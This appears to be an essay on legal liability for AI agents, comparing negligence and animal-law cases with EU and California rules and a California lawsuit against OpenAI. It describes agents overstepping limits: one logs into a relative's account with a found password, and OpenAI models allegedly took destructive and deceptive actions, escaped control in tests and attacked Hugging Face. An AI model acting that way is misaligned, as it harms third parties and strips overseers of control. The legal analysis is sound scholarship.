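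In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled in his favour because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though the explosion was not.

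By contrast, the claimant lost in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). Somebody at the factory where he worked knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Everyone knew that the liquid might splash, but not that the heat would change the cover chemically. About a minute later, the liquid erupted and burned him. The Court of Appeal reasoned that an eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash.

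These two decisions are hard to reconcile, because "burns from hot liquid" would cover both a splash and an eruption, just as "burns from a lamp" covered the explosion. The result depends on how broadly the judges describe the harm. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen children playing on the boat, but not this accident. The House of Lords thought it enough that the council could have foreseen children meddling with the boat and hurting themselves.

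In a negligence case over the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would likewise want a narrow description of the harm and the claimant would want a broad one.

Even a foreseeable risk may be small enough to ignore. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground. Batsmen had hit balls into the road only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. A software company can seldom rely on a risk being this rare, because it has so many customers. If an agent does something harmful on one errand in a million, a single household can reasonably ignore the risk, but a company whose agents run 100 million errands a year should expect about 100 cases.

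### Tigers and horses

Strict liability does not depend on fault. The reasoning, as Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, is that someone who is allowed to use a dangerous object for her own purposes should also bear the loss if the danger materialises. The victim has to prove only that this happened.

English law on animals applies this idea in a stricter and a looser form. Under the Animals Act 1971, a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its fully grown members are normally likely either to cause severe damage unless restrained or to cause severe damage if they cause any. Tigers meet both conditions, so a tiger's keeper must pay for the damage it does even if she took every precaution and did not know it was dangerous. She has only a few defences, such as that the injured person was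 entirely at fault or had voluntarily accepted the risk.

People do commonly domesticate horses, so a horse's keeper is strictly liable only if three things are true:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
2. This likelihood was due to characteristics that the species does not normally have, or does not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
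3. The keeper knew about those characteristics.

The second requirement was the difficult one in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), which the House of Lords decided. One night in August 1996, three horses in a Devon field panicked, and nobody ever found out why. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and fled for more than a mile to a busy dual carriageway, where one of them crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. He claimed that the horses' owners had not fenced the field properly, but the trial judge found no negligence, so his claim depended on strict liability.

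Horses do not normally run through fences, but any horse might if it were frightened enough. The judges had to decide whether that made the bolting abnormal. The Act could be read as making a keeper liable for behaviour that the species shows only in special circumstances, in which case Mirvahedy should win. It could also be read as covering only behaviour that is unusual for the species even in those circumstances, in which case he should lose. He won by three votes to two (Mulheron, 2016, *Liability for Animals*).

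The dispute is about which statistical norm to use. The van driver's detour was unusual for her working days overall but normal for days when the bridge was closed. The horse's flight was likewise unusual for horses in general but normal for terrified ones.

The best argument against the majority is that any moment is a "particular time", so their reading may exclude nothing. Lord Nicholls, in the majority, called this argument cogent and accepted that most dangerous behaviour would qualify. But he suggested that a cow that stumbles and falls on someone might not, because the danger comes from its weight, and cows are always heavy. He also saw good policy arguments on both sides. People who choose to keep an animal that they know can be dangerous could fairly bear the risk, but so could everyone else, as part of the give and take of living among horses. He thought Parliament had already made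 that choice, although in language he called opaque. In 2009 the government consulted on changing the Act, but Parliament has not amended it.

The keeper's knowledge can also be general. Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act*, a law firm's bulletin about a later case, explains that a keeper need only know that horses tend to behave in this way in certain circumstances, not that her own horse has ever done so.

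### The horse that could shy at anything

Lord Walker, another judge in *Mirvahedy*, thought that one sign of a characteristic belonging to "particular circumstances" is that observers can predict how animals of the species will react in those circumstances. Oddly, this means a keeper may be strictly liable for a horse's predictable reactions but not for its unpredictable ones.

In the High Court case *Hazel Boyd v Debbie Hughes* (2025), a professional rider was cantering Foxy, a young racehorse, when the horse moved sharply to the right. She fell off and badly injured her elbow. Neither she nor the rider behind her saw anything that could have startled him. The judge dismissed Boyd's claim because such a movement was not likely to unseat a rider, and a fall on that surface was not likely to cause severe injury. In the only comprehensive statistics available, which came from falls at riding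 competitions, two riders in 74 had been severely hurt.

He added that she would have lost on the second requirement anyway. Foxy might shy at a shaft of sunlight, a branch, a rabbit or nothing at all, so nobody could describe the particular circumstances in which he did it. The judge contrasted this with horses that rear or bolt at an identifiable fright. Of the earlier decisions he reviewed, these four mostly fit the contrast:

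| Case | What the horse did | Second requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| *Clark v Bowlt* (2006) | Moved from a verge into the road, with no sign of panic | No |
| *Welsh v Stokes* (2007) | Reared because it did not want to go forward | Yes |
| *Freeman v Higher Park Farm* (2008) | Bucked as it began to canter | No, for lack of evidence about when horses buck |
| *Goldsmith v Patchcott* (2012) | Reared and bucked when something startled it | Yes |

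The High Court's *Bodey v Hall* (2011) fits less well. A pony-trap tipped over when the horse pulling it shot forward, and no one knew why. The judge was willing to treat running away from an unknown stimulus as a characteristic within the Act, but he also found that the injured passenger, who knew horses well, had understood the risk when she agreed to come.

The judge in *Boyd* wanted a describable trigger because an owner who knows what sets a horse off can avoid it, insure against the consequences or decide not to take the risk. This is convincing about avoidance but less so about insurance, because an insurer only needs to know how often horses like Foxy throw their riders, not what will startle him.

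### What carries over to AI

Animal law shows that courts can hold someone liable for what another agent does without deciding whether that agent has a mind. Lord Walker said that an animal's "characteristics" must be visible in its behaviour, not hidden in its psyche. Courts could likewise classify an AI system's dangerous tendencies by its behaviour, without deciding whether it intended anything.

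The rule about tigers would also suit some AI work. A company that removes the safeguards from a skilled hacking system to test it resembles someone who keeps a tiger. Under such a rule, the company could be made to pay for an escape however carefully it had contained the system, and it could not use a surprising escape route as an excuse.

But the Act relies on knowing what fully grown members of a species normally do, and people have had thousands of years to observe tigers and horses. AI companies replace their models every few months. One model can also behave very differently depending on its instructions and tools. OpenAI found that a model was far less likely to compromise infrastructure under the conditions OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. So a list of dangerous uses would probably work better than a list of dangerous models.

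The exemption for domesticated species also fits AI poorly. Horses are familiar, and people have had time to build fences and learn how to behave around them. More than a billion people now use AI, but their familiarity with it does not mean they know what makes it behave unpredictably.

The test for horses would give strange results if applied to the ink-buying agent. Logging in to the relative's account is like bolting, because the agent does it only in describable circumstances, when the price is over the limit. The random order for 61 cartridges is more like Foxy's sidestep. The owner might therefore be strictly liable for the login but not for the random order, although a company with enough records could forecast how often each happens.

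Investigators can often rerun a software agent to look for what triggered its behaviour, but they could not repeat the Devon horses' fright to find out what caused it.

Finally, a horse usually has an obvious keeper. An AI agent may have a company that trained the model, another that built a product from it and a customer who set it to work, all of whom can influence what it does.

### Whether anyone in the chain can foresee enough

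Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that the usual ways of assigning liability fail under this arrangement. They say courts can assign liability as long as either the user firmly controls the output or the developer can clearly foresee the uses and harms. If someone uses a chatbot to draft a contract and it contains mistakes, the user is the obvious one to hold liable. If a machine makes medical diagnoses without supervision, its manufacturer at least knows what it is for. They think agents weaken both the user's control and the developer's foresight, for three reasons.

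Users may feel more in control than they are. Someone who cannot program, for example, may publish AI-written code and be unable to notice its security flaws. The user and the agent also keep adjusting to each other, until it is impossible to say whose decision led to a harm. Developers cannot rely on a fixed idea of a system's intended use, because its purpose can drift. A tool for drafting contracts might end up being used to make financial forecasts.

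Mukherjee and Chang therefore argue against trying to separate human from machine contributions when nobody can trace them. When harm occurs, they favour strict liability for the organisations involved, or no-fault compensation schemes in particular industries.

Mukherjee and Chang's examples support a narrower conclusion. The developer of a code-writing tool knows that such tools write insecure code, even though it cannot foresee which customer will publish which flaw. It can therefore foresee the type of harm, which is normally what negligence requires. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that an employer whose hiring agent learns to discriminate might escape liability because it did not control the agent. Yet they acknowledge that American discrimination law already holds employers responsible for the results of such tools, even when somebody else built them.

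Their worry about blaming the wrong person is harder to answer. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a machine they could barely control, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Their example is a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot switched on. Foreseeing a type of accident does not help a person who has no realistic chance of preventing it.

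Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how the knowledge needed to foresee problems is spread along the supply chain. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not how people will use it. The companies that adapt it know more about its use but often have less technical skill. The user knows the task best but may never hear about the model's known faults, sometimes because the developer keeps them confidential. Reed and colleagues would assign responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the regulated business that uses the AI remaining primarily responsible.

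The developer of the ink-buying agent may know that its models sometimes use passwords they come across. A second company may have connected the model to email, and the owner knows that his inbox contains the relative's password. Each of these facts seems harmless by itself, but anyone who knew all three would have seen the danger. A duty on developers to pass on warnings would bring some of this knowledge together, but it would not help with risks that arise only when the parts interact. Reed and colleagues think that relying on people to foresee and control an AI's behaviour may become increasingly unworkable.

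Courts might also find evidence of foresight in the AI system itself. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) offers this as a more conservative alternative to their first proposal. Courts could treat three features of a system as evidence about the people behind it: its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care they took. They would use this evidence, together with a map of who influenced what, to divide liability among developers, companies and users, without making the system a legal person.

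Suppose a self-driving car crashes, and its records show that it predicted a 30% chance that a shape ahead was a cyclist but did not slow down. No human knew about the shape at the time, but the designers chose how the car would respond to a 30% chance. The prediction is therefore good evidence that they could have prevented the crash. An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not reflect what caused the agent's behaviour. Companies might stop recording predictions if they expected claimants to use them in court.

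A victim must still prove her case. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They argue that an expert could struggle to prove a fault or link it to the injury, even if the manufacturer handed over its documents, training data and logs. They conclude that lawmakers should ease the burden of proof on victims.

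### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Mukherjee and Chang note that it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove negligence.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant need only show that this is likely. The court must then presume it unless the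 manufacturer shows otherwise.

Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Proving this is much harder than showing that the company itself did not expect the problem. The directive covers only some kinds of harm, chiefly injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so the owner of the ink-buying agent could not use it to recover the price of 61 unwanted cartridges.

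California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, the foreseeability of the harm and who else was at fault. The statute thus treats a system's autonomy and the foreseeability of harm as separate matters, which seems right, since people can often foresee what an autonomous agent will do.

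### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably".

Harm can be foreseeable even when the exact conduct that causes it is not. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open can predict that the tiger may hurt someone without knowing where it will go. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, removed their safeguards for testing, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. If that is true, the models' unpredictability was a reason for OpenAI to take more care.

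*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Such a record would make another loss of control easier to foresee, whatever form it took.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no less careful than its competitors, but it makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, since every lab apparently knew about it.

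The state is suing under a law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Because this is not an ordinary negligence claim, the case may not settle how far foreseeability extends. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and any profits from the alleged violations. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

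### Weapons with unpredictable effects

Governments are debating whether to ban weapons that are unpredictable in certain ways, since compensation would come too late for the people killed. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and strict limits on the rest.

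The Red Cross position concerns a weapon's overall effects rather than each of its actions. The Red Cross says that the user of any autonomous weapon does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the precise time and place of a strike. A rule requiring users to predict each strike would therefore ban all such weapons. Under the proposed rule, a commander might use a system that intercepts incoming missiles at sea without knowing which missile it will hit next, provided she knows what kinds of object it will attack, in what area and for how long.

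The existing laws of war forbid attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as those laws require. A missile that weaves unpredictably to avoid being shot down can satisfy this rule if it reliably ends at a military target. A weapon that cannot distinguish a tank from a school bus can break the rule even if it moves in a perfectly straight line.

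In 2023, governments at UN talks in Geneva asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and to report to a conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. No treaty specifically on these weapons is in force yet.
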